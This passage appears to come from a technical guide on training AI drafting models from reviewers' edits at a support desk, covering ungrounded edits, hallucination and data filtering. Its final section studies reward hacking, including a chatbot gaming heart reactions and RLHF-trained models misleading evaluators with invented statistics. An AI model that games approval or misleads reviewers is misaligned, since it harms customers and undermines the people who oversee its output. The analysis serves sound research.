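The model that received only the original sentence was in effect a new drafting model, and it scored worse than leaving the drafts uncorrected. This is partly because the measure favours text that stays close to the old draft. But the last two rows show why a rewriter should receive the context as well as the draft. A rewriter that doesn't see the returns policy could learn that reviewers often change "Please pay the return postage", but it couldn't learn when that sentence is correct.

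The gains from rewriting shrank as the drafts got better. *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018) describes an entry that improved the output of an older, statistical translation system by 10 points on BLEU, a score for overlap with a human text. All the entries were weak on the output of a neural network. The paper suggests that putting the same effort into the translation system would have beaten all of them, which is a reason to retrain the drafting model where possible.

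*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that correctors based on large language models improved neural translations in 2024 but struggled again in 2025, when language models also wrote most of the drafts. The 2025 test had 6,000 translations from English into six languages. Three teams submitted six entries. Two entries raised the average quality score, by 0.020 and 0.003 on a scale from roughly 0 to 1, and the other four lowered it. An entry instructed to correct only errors lowered it by 0.006.

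The winner retranslated the original text with a language model chosen for the target language, so it didn't really correct the drafts. Its largest gain, 0.037, was in Icelandic, and Lavie and colleagues note that correction generally helps most where the first translation is weak. The scores come from a model that estimates quality, so they are only a substitute for human judgment.

The 2026 competition has no correction task. Instead, entrants decide whether a translation is free of errors and could be published without further human work, according to WMT (2026). An approval classifier at a support desk does a similar job. The conference is due to meet at the end of October.

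Trained rewriters may still be worthwhile for local rules that a general model doesn't know, such as a shop's returns policy. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports on a similar case, correcting English–Turkish translations of scientific texts with a glossary of approved terms. A small model trained for the task beat GPT-5.2, though models remained well behind human experts in following expert terminology.

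### How much damage cancels the repairs

A simple count explains why better drafts are harder to improve. Let F be the number of faulty drafts and S the number of sound ones. If the rewriter repairs a share r of the faulty drafts and damages a share m of the sound ones, the number of faulty drafts afterwards is:

F(1 − r) + S × m

At the support desk, F is 200 and S is 800. If a rewriter repairs half of the faulty drafts but damages 15% of the sound ones, it leaves 100 faulty drafts unrepaired and creates 120 new ones. The total is 220, which is 20 more than the desk started with. The rewriter breaks even when m = rF / S, which is 12.5% here. If a better drafting model left only 50 faulty drafts in 1,000, the same rewriter would have to damage less than 2.6% of the sound ones to reduce the number of faulty drafts.

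The approval classifier can keep most sound drafts away from the rewriter. This table assumes that it selects 150 of the faulty drafts and 80 of the sound ones (all figures are illustrative):

| | Rewriter gets every draft | Rewriter gets selected drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts it never receives | 0 | 50 |
| Faulty drafts it fails to repair | 100 | 75 |
| Sound drafts it damages | 120 | 12 |
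| Faulty drafts afterwards | 220 | 137 |

Rewriting only the drafts that the classifier selects turns a net loss of 20 sound drafts into a net gain of 63, even though the rewriter's error rates stay the same. Among the selected drafts, the rewriter could damage up to 94% of the sound ones (75 of 80) before it did more harm than good. However, the classifier misses 50 faulty drafts, of which the rewriter would have repaired 25.

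*Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (2025) lists three ways to combine a quality score with a corrector. The score can determine whether the corrector runs, as in the table, or indicate which words it should change. The third option is to run the corrector on every draft and use the score to choose the better of the two versions. This is riskier for a desk whose classifier was trained only on the drafting model's text, because its scores for the corrector's text may be wrong.

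Counting faulty drafts gives every fault the same weight. If the rewriter mostly repairs clumsy greetings but occasionally changes a refund from $15 to $50, the desk could send fewer faulty replies but lose more money. If the average new fault costs twice as much as the average repaired one, the break-even damage rate for a rewriter that gets every draft falls from 12.5% to 6.25%.

The desk also needs a fairly large test to tell whether the model damages more or less than 12.5% of sound drafts. A person has to judge each changed draft, since a reworded reply may be just as good and software can't tell by comparing the texts. If a check of 200 sound drafts finds 30 damaged, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%. Even with 800 sound drafts and the same 15% rate, the low end of the range would be only just above 12.5%.

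### Changes that a reviewer can accept one at a time

A rewriting model can limit damage by proposing small changes that a person can accept or reject. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to do this for rude or unclear arguments from online debates. They observed that people tend to make self-contained edits that keep the meaning, while language models make several scattered changes that depend on one another and often alter the meaning.

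In the lamp reply, a scattered edit to "Please pay the return postage" might replace "Please" with "We" and, separately, "return postage" with "postage for you". A reviewer who accepted only the second change would send "Please pay the postage for you". A self-contained edit replaces the whole sentence, so the reviewer can accept or reject it and either choice leaves a coherent sentence.

Ziegenbein and colleagues call a suggested edit human-like if it passes three tests, each applied to the sentence with only that edit made:

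- **Similarity:** the new sentence is close enough in meaning to the old one, with a limit that 99% of human edits would meet.
- **Fluency:** a classifier finds that the edit hasn't made the grammar worse.
- **Conformity:** the sequence of kept, deleted, added and replaced words resembles the sequences in human edits.

The limits come from a collection of 172,692 human edits to Wikipedia, scientific papers and news articles. The model therefore needs no edit pairs from online debates. The reward for a set of suggestions is:

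reward = α × A + (1 − α) × h

Here h is the share of suggestions that pass all three tests, and α sets the balance between the two parts. A is a classifier's score for how appropriate the argument is after applying only the suggestions that pass, and it is zero if none do. With α at 0.5, a model that makes four suggestions, three of which pass, and reaches an A of 0.6 scores 0.675. A model that makes a single sweeping rewrite scores zero if the rewrite fails any of the tests, even if the resulting text is polite.

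They tested the method on 225 inappropriate arguments:

| Model | Edits that pass all three tests | Arguments made appropriate by all edits | Arguments made appropriate by passing edits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 54.3% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| The same, rewarded for appropriateness only | 31.6% | 89.8% | 32.4% |
| The same, full reward | 66.9% | 42.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 61.8% | 61.8% | 39.6% |

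A model rewarded only for appropriateness repaired nearly 90% of the arguments, but mostly through changes that failed the tests. Training with the full reward led to more edits that an author could accept separately. GPT-5 nearly matched that result and did better on the other two measures without any training for the task, so a desk should try written instructions first.

Human evaluators also saw less difference than the automatic tests did. They rated human-likeness at 4.46 out of 5 for the trained model and 4.42 for the untrained one, and only the improvement in fluency was statistically significant. None of the three tests checks whether a reply is true. "We pay the postage" and "You pay the postage" differ by one word and are equally fluent, so a desk would also need to check replies against the policy.

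Ziegenbein and colleagues then ran the trained model on its own output for 11 rounds. The share of appropriate arguments rose by 24 percentage points, but small changes added up and the text drifted from its original meaning. Evaluators still ranked the eleventh version first in 82% of comparisons. They were judging overall quality and hadn't written the arguments, so they had less reason than the writers to mind the change in meaning. A reviewer who judges a reply by how well it reads could likewise prefer a policy that has drifted. Ziegenbein and colleagues recommend that authors review the suggestions, and they advise against using the system to rewrite text automatically.

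### Turning code reviewers' comments into fixes

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for a model that Meta's engineers use in their daily work. When an engineer proposes a change to the company's software, a colleague reviews it and leaves comments, and the engineer revises the code. The model receives the code and one comment and writes the revision. The comment is like a very detailed stated reason for an edit, which makes the task easier than correcting a draft without a comment.

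The training data came from the review log, which pairs each comment with the programmer's later change. Many pairs were unsuitable because the comment was unclear or asked for no change. Programmers also often answered several comments with one revision, so annotators had to isolate the part that belonged to each. Two experts checked 5,000 pairs and found 2,900 suitable. Contract workers then spent 14 weeks bringing the total to 18,000. A classifier trained on their judgments added another 46,000 in less than a day. In a test, about 12% of the pairs it accepted were unsuitable, so some 5,500 of the 46,000 may be unsuitable too.

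| | GPT-4o | Trained on 2,900 pairs | Trained on 64,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix identical to the programmer's, in tests | 59.2% | 63.1% | 68.0% |
| Fix applied, of comments that called for one | 10.5% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Fix applied, of fixes shown | 21.3% | 27.6% | 28.7% |

Programmers applied far fewer fixes in practice than the test results would suggest. Senior engineers picked the 206 test examples for their clear comments and accurate fixes, whereas the live system must handle whatever reviewers write. The live figures also come from successive months rather than a randomized comparison, so other changes at Meta could account for some of the improvement.

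The system filters both the model's input and its output. A classifier first selects the comments that call for a code change, so the model doesn't receive comments that are only questions or remarks. After the model writes a fix, the system shows it only if the new code passes automatic tests or the reviewer approves it. A support desk has no test suite for replies, but a simple program could block any rewrite that contains an amount, date or order number found in neither the draft nor the context.

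Clicks were an incomplete record here too, because programmers often copied a suggested fix into their own editor instead of pressing "Accept". Maddila and colleagues therefore also searched the final code for the suggested fix.

### Before review, beside the draft or instead of review

Meta's most useful result is that suggested fixes slowed review when reviewers could see them. In a randomized trial, code spent 5.5% longer in review than it did without the fixes, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at it. Reviewers said they felt they had to check the suggestions before approving. Maddila and colleagues then collapsed the fixes for reviewers and left them open for the programmers who had to make the changes. In a second trial, neither measure rose significantly, and programmers applied about as many fixes as before. In Google's similar system, the reviewer has to approve each fix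 first, but Maddila and colleagues note that its effect on review time is unknown.

At a support desk, the reviewer also makes the correction, so the desk can't hide the suggestion from one person and show it to another. It can put the rewriter in one of three places.

If the rewriter runs before review, the reviewer sees the rewritten reply in place of the draft. When the classifier selects which drafts to rewrite, 137 of 1,000 replies reach the reviewer with a fault, instead of 200. Reviewers who catch 80% of faults would let through about 27 instead of 40, with no extra reading. But they can't see what the rewriter changed, and any mistake it introduced reads as smoothly as the rest. The record needs the original draft, the rewrite and the final text. If it stores only the last two, the developer will treat corrections of the rewriter's work as corrections of the drafting model's, and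 nobody will be able to measure the harm the rewriter does.

Showing the rewrite beside the draft lets the reviewer reject bad changes, and each accepted or rejected change becomes a separate label. It also lets the reviewer make a correction with one click, which could reduce the missed errors that Beck and colleagues linked to extra work. However, a 6.7% increase in reading time would add about 54 minutes to 1,000 reviews of 48 seconds each. If a ready-made correction saved 40 seconds of typing on each of the 75 repaired drafts, the desk would save 50 minutes, so better corrections are a stronger reason than speed to show the two versions together.

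The rewriter can also replace human review. The desk would then send 137 faulty replies per 1,000, as many as if people reviewed every reply and caught 31.5% of faults. A desk whose reviewers catch only 13.6% would therefore send fewer faulty replies by switching. However, 12 of the 137 were sound until the rewriter changed them, and a rewriter trained on reviewers' edits mostly repairs the kinds of fault that reviewers notice, so it may leave all ten serious faults in place. Automatic rewriting is easier to justify for greetings and delivery times than for refunds.

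If no one reviews the rewritten replies, the log also has no human corrections to train on. The desk should mark these replies as unreviewed, as it does with automatically approved drafts, and include some of them in its random audits. Auditors should also see the original draft, so they can tell faults the model failed to fix from faults it added.

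## Edits that should not be learned

Suppose an AI system drafts a summary of a patient's hospital stay from the notes on file. While a clinician reviews the draft, the laboratory phones her with a potassium result, and she adds it to the summary. The edit is correct, and the patient's next doctor may need it. But the result was not in the notes the system was given. If a developer trains the system to imitate the edited summary, it learns to include a potassium result whether or not its input contains one, and may make one up for the next patient.

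The sentence about the replacement in the lamp reply causes the same problem. Suppose reviewers handle 100 replies about damaged goods and add "A replacement leaves our warehouse tomorrow" to the 40 where it is true. Nothing in the context shows which 40. A model that copies the reviewers' habits accurately will add the sentence to about 40 of the next 100 replies, whatever is in stock. If the sentence is again true for 40 of the 100, about 24 of the model's 40 promises will be false.

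An ungrounded edit adds or changes content that the model's input doesn't support. Training on such edits may also damage facts the model already had right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn new facts more slowly than familiar ones and, after learning them, can make more mistakes about things they knew before. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) traces much of this to interference between similar items. After a model learned that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It didn't make these mistakes when the new item's name was a meaningless code. These experiments concern facts that a model recalls from memory. A support reply should rest on the order and policy in its context, so the effect at a support desk may be smaller.

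### Sorting edits by what the model could have known

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, propose a way to separate edits worth learning from the rest. They first split each edited document into atomic edits, each of which is the smallest change made for a single reason. The lamp reply contains two, the corrected postage and the added replacement. They then classify each atomic edit in three ways:

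| Distinction | What it depends on | Examples from the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | Whether the edit changes medical content or only form and style | Correcting the postage, or turning a paragraph into a list |
| Grounded or ungrounded | Whether the model's input supports the change | Correcting the postage from the policy, or adding a replacement date from the warehouse |
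| Global or personal | Whether most clinicians would make the same change | Correcting the postage, or changing "Kind regards" to "Warm wishes" |

A desk would replace "clinical" with "factual". The second distinction applies only to edits that change content, since a bulleted list needs no evidence.

An ungrounded edit can be correct. The model that sorts the edits, called the tagger, also records whether an ungrounded edit contradicts the notes, has no support in them, or is a doubtful inference from them. At a support desk, contradictions deserve a closer look. If a reviewer writes that the customer bought two lamps and the order shows one, either the reviewer or the order system is wrong.

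Most real edits change content, so the question of grounding comes up often. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes that AI systems had drafted from recorded visits. Forty percent involved tests, procedures or orders, and 27% involved medication, while only about 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. But they couldn't tell from the text alone why a clinician had made a change. In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" twice a day to "Keppra 500 mg" twice a day. The clinician could have taken the dose from the conversation, the patient's chart or memory, and the model could have got it right only if the dose came from the conversation.

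### The estimate from 30,000 visits

Jeong and colleagues estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. Their data came from 30,000 visits in more than 50 medical specialties, where a commercial product drafted the note from the conversation. The tagger flagged 57% of the notes. A team member checked 20 of the flagged notes at random and confirmed 80% of them, which gives an estimate of 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80).

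With only 20 notes checked, the confirmed share could range from about 58% to 92%, which puts the estimate between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits in notes that the tagger didn't flag, so the true figure could be higher. Outsiders can't check the estimate because the notes are private. Even 33% would be a serious problem for a developer who planned to train on every edit.

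### What happened when models learned from every edit

Because real clinicians' edits aren't public, Jeong and colleagues simulated them using MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. They took 5,821 admissions and had three small language models summarize each stay from the earlier notes, leaving out admissions whose notes were too long for a given model. GPT-5.5 then simulated the clinician's edits by changing each draft's content, and then its style, to match the summary a real clinician had written for that patient. Every added fact therefore came from a real clinician, whether or not it appeared in the notes. Nurse practitioners examined 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

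The team trained each model to imitate the edited summaries. They measured how well the medical terms in its new summaries matched those in clinicians' summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how accurate the summaries were against the notes, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Match with clinicians, before training | After | Accuracy against the notes, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
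| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

A developer who only compared the three models' output with clinicians' summaries would have seen a large improvement in each model, even though the team had first removed unsupported facts from the summaries used for that comparison. A support desk that tests a new drafting model only against old final texts could make the same mistake.

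Training on summaries that clinicians wrote themselves, without an AI draft, also made all three models less faithful to the notes. The cause is therefore that clinicians know things the model doesn't, so replies that staff write from scratch carry the same risk as edited ones.

The simulated edits were probably much heavier than real ones. Editing lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas the cancer doctors in Chen and colleagues' study shortened their drafts by only nine words on average. By the tagger's count, each edited Llama summary contained about 25 atomic edits, of which about seven were ungrounded, while only an estimated 45% of the real notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. Training on real edits may therefore do less damage than these figures suggest, but no published test on real edits was available to confirm this.

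### Reverting part of an edit

Jeong and colleagues remove unwanted edits from the training data in three steps:

1. The tagger, again GPT-5.5, receives the draft, the edited summary and the notes. It lists every atomic edit with the exact words before and after.
2. For each unwanted edit, the system deletes what the clinician added, restores what the clinician removed, or puts the draft's wording back where the clinician replaced it.
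3. A language model repairs any broken sentences without adding facts.

Qwen's results were almost the same when the team skipped the third step and trained on the broken sentences.

For the lamp reply, this process would keep the corrected postage and delete the sentence about the replacement. The team also tried reverting only some of the ungrounded edits in Qwen's training data, which shows how much depends on catching them all:

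| Ungrounded edits reverted | Match with clinicians | Accuracy (1 to 5) | Claims supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before any training | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90.0% |
| None | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75.3% |
| Half | 0.372 | 2.40 | 81.1% |
| Three-quarters | 0.376 | 2.72 | 82.8% |
| All that the tagger found | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88.0% |

Reverting the ungrounded edits kept nearly all of the model's improvement in matching clinicians and restored most of its lost accuracy. The model had learned very little of value from those edits, even for matching clinicians.

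However, the last quarter of the ungrounded edits accounted for over 40% of the recovery in accuracy, so a tagger that misses one in four of these edits would lose much of the benefit. Where clinicians' judgments were available, the tagger agreed with them about grounding on 75% to 80% of edits, depending on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the tagger, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85. GPT-5.5 had also written the simulated edits, which may have made them easier for it to classify.

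The percentages also don't account for length. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on every edit and 220 after training on the filtered edits. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, the filtered model makes about 2.4 times as many unsupported claims per summary as the original, and the model trained on every edit makes about 6.3 times as many. A reviewer has to find each of these claims, so a desk should track the number of unsupported claims per reply as well as their share of all claims.

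Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten admissions. For each one, three of them judged whether the trained model's summary was better or worse supported by the notes than the original model's:

| Trained on | Better supported | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reverted | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reverted | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten admissions suggest that training on every edit did harm and that filtering prevented most of it, but they are too few to show which filter is better.

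Reversion can restore an error when the draft was wrong. Suppose a draft says that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, and the reviewer, who has just phoned the courier, changes this to Thursday. The filter would restore "Tuesday". That is reasonable if the tracking record in the context gave Tuesday, because the draft matched the model's input. If nothing in the context supported Tuesday, the filter would put a fabricated date into the training data. Deleting the statement is safer when the input supports neither version.

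The filter also needs the exact context the model received. Jeong and colleagues note that some of their edits may look ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks notes that the clinician had. A desk that stored only a link to its current returns policy would have a similar problem once the policy changed, because the tagger would label older corrections ungrounded and restore the original mistakes.

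Most of the team list an affiliation with Abridge, which sells software for drafting clinical notes. Jeong and Byun did the work as interns there, and the company helps fund one colleague's laboratory. A vendor has an interest in showing that customers' edits are valuable once it has filtered them. It has less interest in showing that unfiltered edits do harm, so the connection is more reason to doubt the size of the filter's benefit than the need for a filter.

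### Which edits are only personal taste

The tagger was much worse at recognizing personal edits. It agreed with nurse practitioners on 13 of 25 edits (52%). Random labels would have done about as well, because the sample contained nearly equal numbers of edits that the tagger had labeled global and personal. The task was hard for people too, as all three nurse practitioners agreed on only 64% of the edits. Reverting the edits tagged as personal also reduced the match with clinicians' summaries for Qwen and Llama, which suggests that some of those edits were useful.

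An edit that looks like personal taste may have a practical reason. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge's software, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons for their edits. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note states how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has had, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. A tagger that receives only the text can't identify either reason.

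A support desk's log shows who made each edit, which is better evidence of whether an edit is personal than a language model's guess. If seven of eight reviewers add an apology when goods arrive broken, the apology is probably one of the desk's standards. If one reviewer changes "Kind regards" to "Warm wishes" in nearly every reply and nobody else does, the edit is personal. Reviewers must receive similar drafts for this comparison, or any comparison of their strictness, to work.

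The desk should check its busiest reviewers first. Someone who handles 40% of the queue supplies about 40% of the final texts, and a model that imitates those texts will learn that person's habits and apply them for everyone. The desk can still store personal edits as preferences for the person who made them, much as Gao and colleagues' system does.

### What Airbnb's agents preferred and what they sent

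Airbnb's pilot, in which 40 support agents labelled live cases, filtered whole examples instead of parts of edits. The agents worked in a messaging channel where customers expected a reply within hours, and Zhao and colleagues checked the labels against the replies they sent. A label conflicted with a reply if, for instance, an agent marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant and then advised the customer to cancel under it. The earlier process had produced its labels offline, from logs and simulations:

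| Label | Agreement with replies, offline | Agreement with replies, during work |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies is better | 0.635 | 0.832 |
| Whether the agent adopted the reply | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Whether each document was relevant | 0.436 | 0.923 |

The improvement is largest for documents, probably because an agent who has just answered a customer knows which documents helped. Some increase was likely anyway, since people tend to label their own recent choices consistently. Agreement also doesn't show that a reply was correct.

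Even with these labels, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to remove examples that didn't follow the instructions or showed signs that an agent's labels conflicted with the reply. This filter removed 14.3% of the examples for training the models that find documents and 34.5% of those for training the model that writes replies. It raised the citation accuracy score from 0.112 to 0.131, while helpfulness and correctness hardly changed. As in the hospital experiment, the benefit was mainly in how well the output matched its sources.

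The citation score is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites documents A and B and the person cites A, C and D, the score is 1/4, or 0.25. The filtered model's score of 0.131 is still low, meaning it mostly cited different documents from the ones people chose.

Training on preferred replies alone made citations less accurate. Adding a second filter, which kept only the preferred replies that agents had also adopted, more than reversed that loss but removed about two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness. The filter may have improved accuracy because an agent comparing two replies can favour the more fluent one without checking its sources, but has more reason to check them before sending a reply to a customer. The helpfulness score came partly from a model trained on people's preferences, which may have exaggerated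 the gain from training on preferences alone. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Filtering by adoption is easy to apply because most support software already records whether an agent used the model's reply. But the filter can't remove one bad sentence from a good reply, and an agent may adopt a reply and then add a fact the model had no access to.

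### Four ways to handle an ungrounded edit

Applied to the lamp reply, the possible remedies give the model different training examples:

| Remedy | Change to the context | Text the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the edit pair | – | None |
| Revert the ungrounded part | None | "You have 30 days to return the lamp. We pay the postage." |
| Supply the missing information | Add the warehouse's shipping record | The reviewer's full reply |
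| Leave a marked gap | None | "You have 30 days to return the lamp. We pay the postage. [Is a replacement on its way?]" |

Dropping the whole pair is simplest, but it also discards the postage correction. If 45% of the desk's 170 edited replies contained an ungrounded edit, the desk would lose about 77 of them. Heavily edited drafts would be more likely to be lost. If each atomic edit had a 10% chance of being ungrounded, the desk would drop 10% of the replies with one edit and 65% of those with ten.

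Reverting keeps the useful part of each edit, but it relies on a tagger that sometimes makes mistakes. It also doesn't reduce the reviewer's work. The model learns to write a correct reply about postage, but someone still has to look up the replacement every time.

Supplying the missing information is the only remedy that lets the model write the full reply, and ungrounded edits are a good guide to what to supply. If reviewers keep adding shipping dates, the desk should connect the warehouse system to the drafting model. Airbnb's agents flagged missing knowledge directly, and training on the pilot's labels raised the share of relevant documents in the top 75 search results from 63.4% to 70.8%. Flagging what was missing took an agent a median of about 1.6 minutes per case, twice as long as a whole review at the shop, so a desk might ask for it only on a sample of edits.

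More information isn't always better, since Zhao and colleagues found that replies became less helpful when the model received more than eight passages. Any information added to the stored context must also have existed when the model wrote the draft. If the reviewer ordered the replacement herself while answering the customer, the shipping record was created after the draft, and adding it would teach the model to rely on a record it will never have when drafting. Much of what clinicians add is already in the patient's chart, but Guo and colleagues note that most of these drafting tools don't have direct access to the chart.

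A marked gap suits facts that only a person can find out. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes related methods, in which a model learns to output a special marker where its input lacks support, or to answer that it doesn't have enough information. To build such examples from a review log, a developer would replace each ungrounded addition with a short question for the reviewer. The software could then block the reply until someone answers or deletes the question. This helps when reviewers are inattentive, because they are more likely to notice a blocked reply than an invented shipping date.

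However, if there are too many gaps, reviewers would get into the habit of deleting them without checking. This will soon happen if the model asks about a replacement in every reply on damaged goods and reviewers delete the question 95% of the time. The desk should keep a question only if reviewers answer it reasonably often. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested marked gaps, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on results.

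Changes to the training method can limit the damage from any ungrounded edits that remain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few examples of facts the model has already learned, late in training, makes it less likely to invent facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* reports a similar benefit from freezing parts of the model when it doesn't need to learn new facts. Both methods address the damage to existing knowledge, but neither gives the model missing information such as the shipping date.

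The desk should keep the original edit in the log for the approval classifier, whichever remedy it chooses for the drafting model. The lamp draft couldn't have mentioned the replacement, but a reviewer still had to add it. If reviewers often add facts to replies about damaged goods, the classifier should learn to send those replies to review.

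## Models trained to win approval

Training a drafting model on reviewers' approvals, or with predicted approval as the reward, pushes the model towards whatever reviewers approve, including the faults they let through. Using an approval classifier only to choose which drafts people review doesn't change what the model writes. If the classifier wrongly passes a draft that misquotes a warranty term, the customer gets a bad reply, but the model won't misquote warranties more often.

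Meta used one classifier both to evaluate its chatbot and to train it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart, which happens to about one message in 1,000. They first scored ten versions of the chatbot that they hadn't trained to win hearts, and the average scores correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts from real users. When they then used the classifier as a reward, hearts rose by up to 28%, but the chatbot also began saying "bye" to people who weren't leaving. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart.

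Rewarding a model for reviewers' actual clicks instead of a classifier's predictions avoids the classifier's errors, but the model still learns from reviewers' mistakes in judging drafts. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, found that training on direct user feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training with a reward model. The report measured only engagement, so we can't tell from it which version served viewers better.

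### Choosing the best of eight drafts

The simplest way to reward approval needs no training at all. The drafting model writes several replies to the same customer, and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted approval. Suppose the desk's drafts come in three kinds, with these illustrative figures:

| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 0.95 |
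| Plainly faulty | 15% | 0.30 |
| Faulty but persuasive | 5% | 0.98 |

Suppose also that the predictions are accurate, so reviewers really do approve 98% of the persuasive faults. If any of the eight drafts is persuasive, it wins, and the chance of that is:

1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34

The share of persuasive faults therefore rises from 5% to about 34%. The effect depends on how many drafts the software can choose from:

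| Drafts to choose from | Sound | Plainly faulty | Faulty but persuasive | Approved by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 85.4% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 81% | under 0.1% | 19% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 66% | 0% | 34% | 96.0% |

Choosing between two drafts cuts the total share of faulty replies from 20% to 12%, but choosing from eight raises it to 34%. Approval rises at every step, so a desk that watches only its approval rate would see no reason to stop at two. The classifier also becomes useless for deciding what to review, because nearly every selected draft has a predicted approval of at least 0.95.

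All of this depends on drafts with persuasive faults having a slightly higher predicted approval (0.98) than sound drafts (0.95). If their predicted approval were 0.94, one could be chosen only when none of the eight drafts was sound, which would happen about three times in a million.

### Three premises

The argument that rewarding approval is dangerous therefore needs three premises:

1. Reviewers approve some faulty drafts more readily than sound ones.
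2. The drafting model can write such drafts.
3. Training makes them more common.

The first premise requires more than inattentive reviewers. Reviewers miss many faults, but a reviewer who approves everything gives sound and faulty drafts the same reward. Training favors faulty drafts only if they get a higher reward than sound ones. At a support desk, for example, a reviewer has to edit an honest draft that leaves a marked gap for a replacement's shipping date, but may approve a draft with an invented date unchanged. If the reward is 1 for approval without edits and 0 for anything else, the draft with the invented date gets the higher reward.

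The second premise is easy to satisfy, because a fault can start out very rare. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a persuasive fault, and the developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate the winners from sets of eight. If the imitation is perfect, the share of drafts with the fault rises to 0.8% after one round, 6% after two and 40% after three. A fault can't win if the model never writes it, but a developer can't confirm from a few hundred drafts that the model never does.

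Experiments can test only the third premise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyzes one kind of persuasive fault, agreement with a user's false belief. Evidence from experiments and deployed systems is needed to show whether the effect appears in ordinary training and how large it is.

### More approvals, no more right answers

The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model on human judgments and then trains a language model to score well on it. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs.

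People then judged output from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had produced it. For the questions, 35 evaluators with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the researchers knew the right answers.

| | Questions, reward from judgments of this task | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programs |
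|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong output approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong output approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so less effort on their part doesn't explain the result.

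However, the question-answering half of this evidence is now much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each passage to a short opening section, so the model lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model received no passage. Neither model had a way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward only convincing arguments.

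Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward, but used a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is less extreme than the cuts to the passages, and they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

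*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argued that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. This is a rather weak defence of a paper about standard training, since the paper doesn't mention either restriction. But some support desks do have a similar restriction. If neither the classifier nor the reviewers can look up warranty terms, approval rewards a confident sentence about the warranty whether or not it is true. Giving both of them the terms is probably the cheapest way for a desk to guard against this.

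### When a few people are easy to win over

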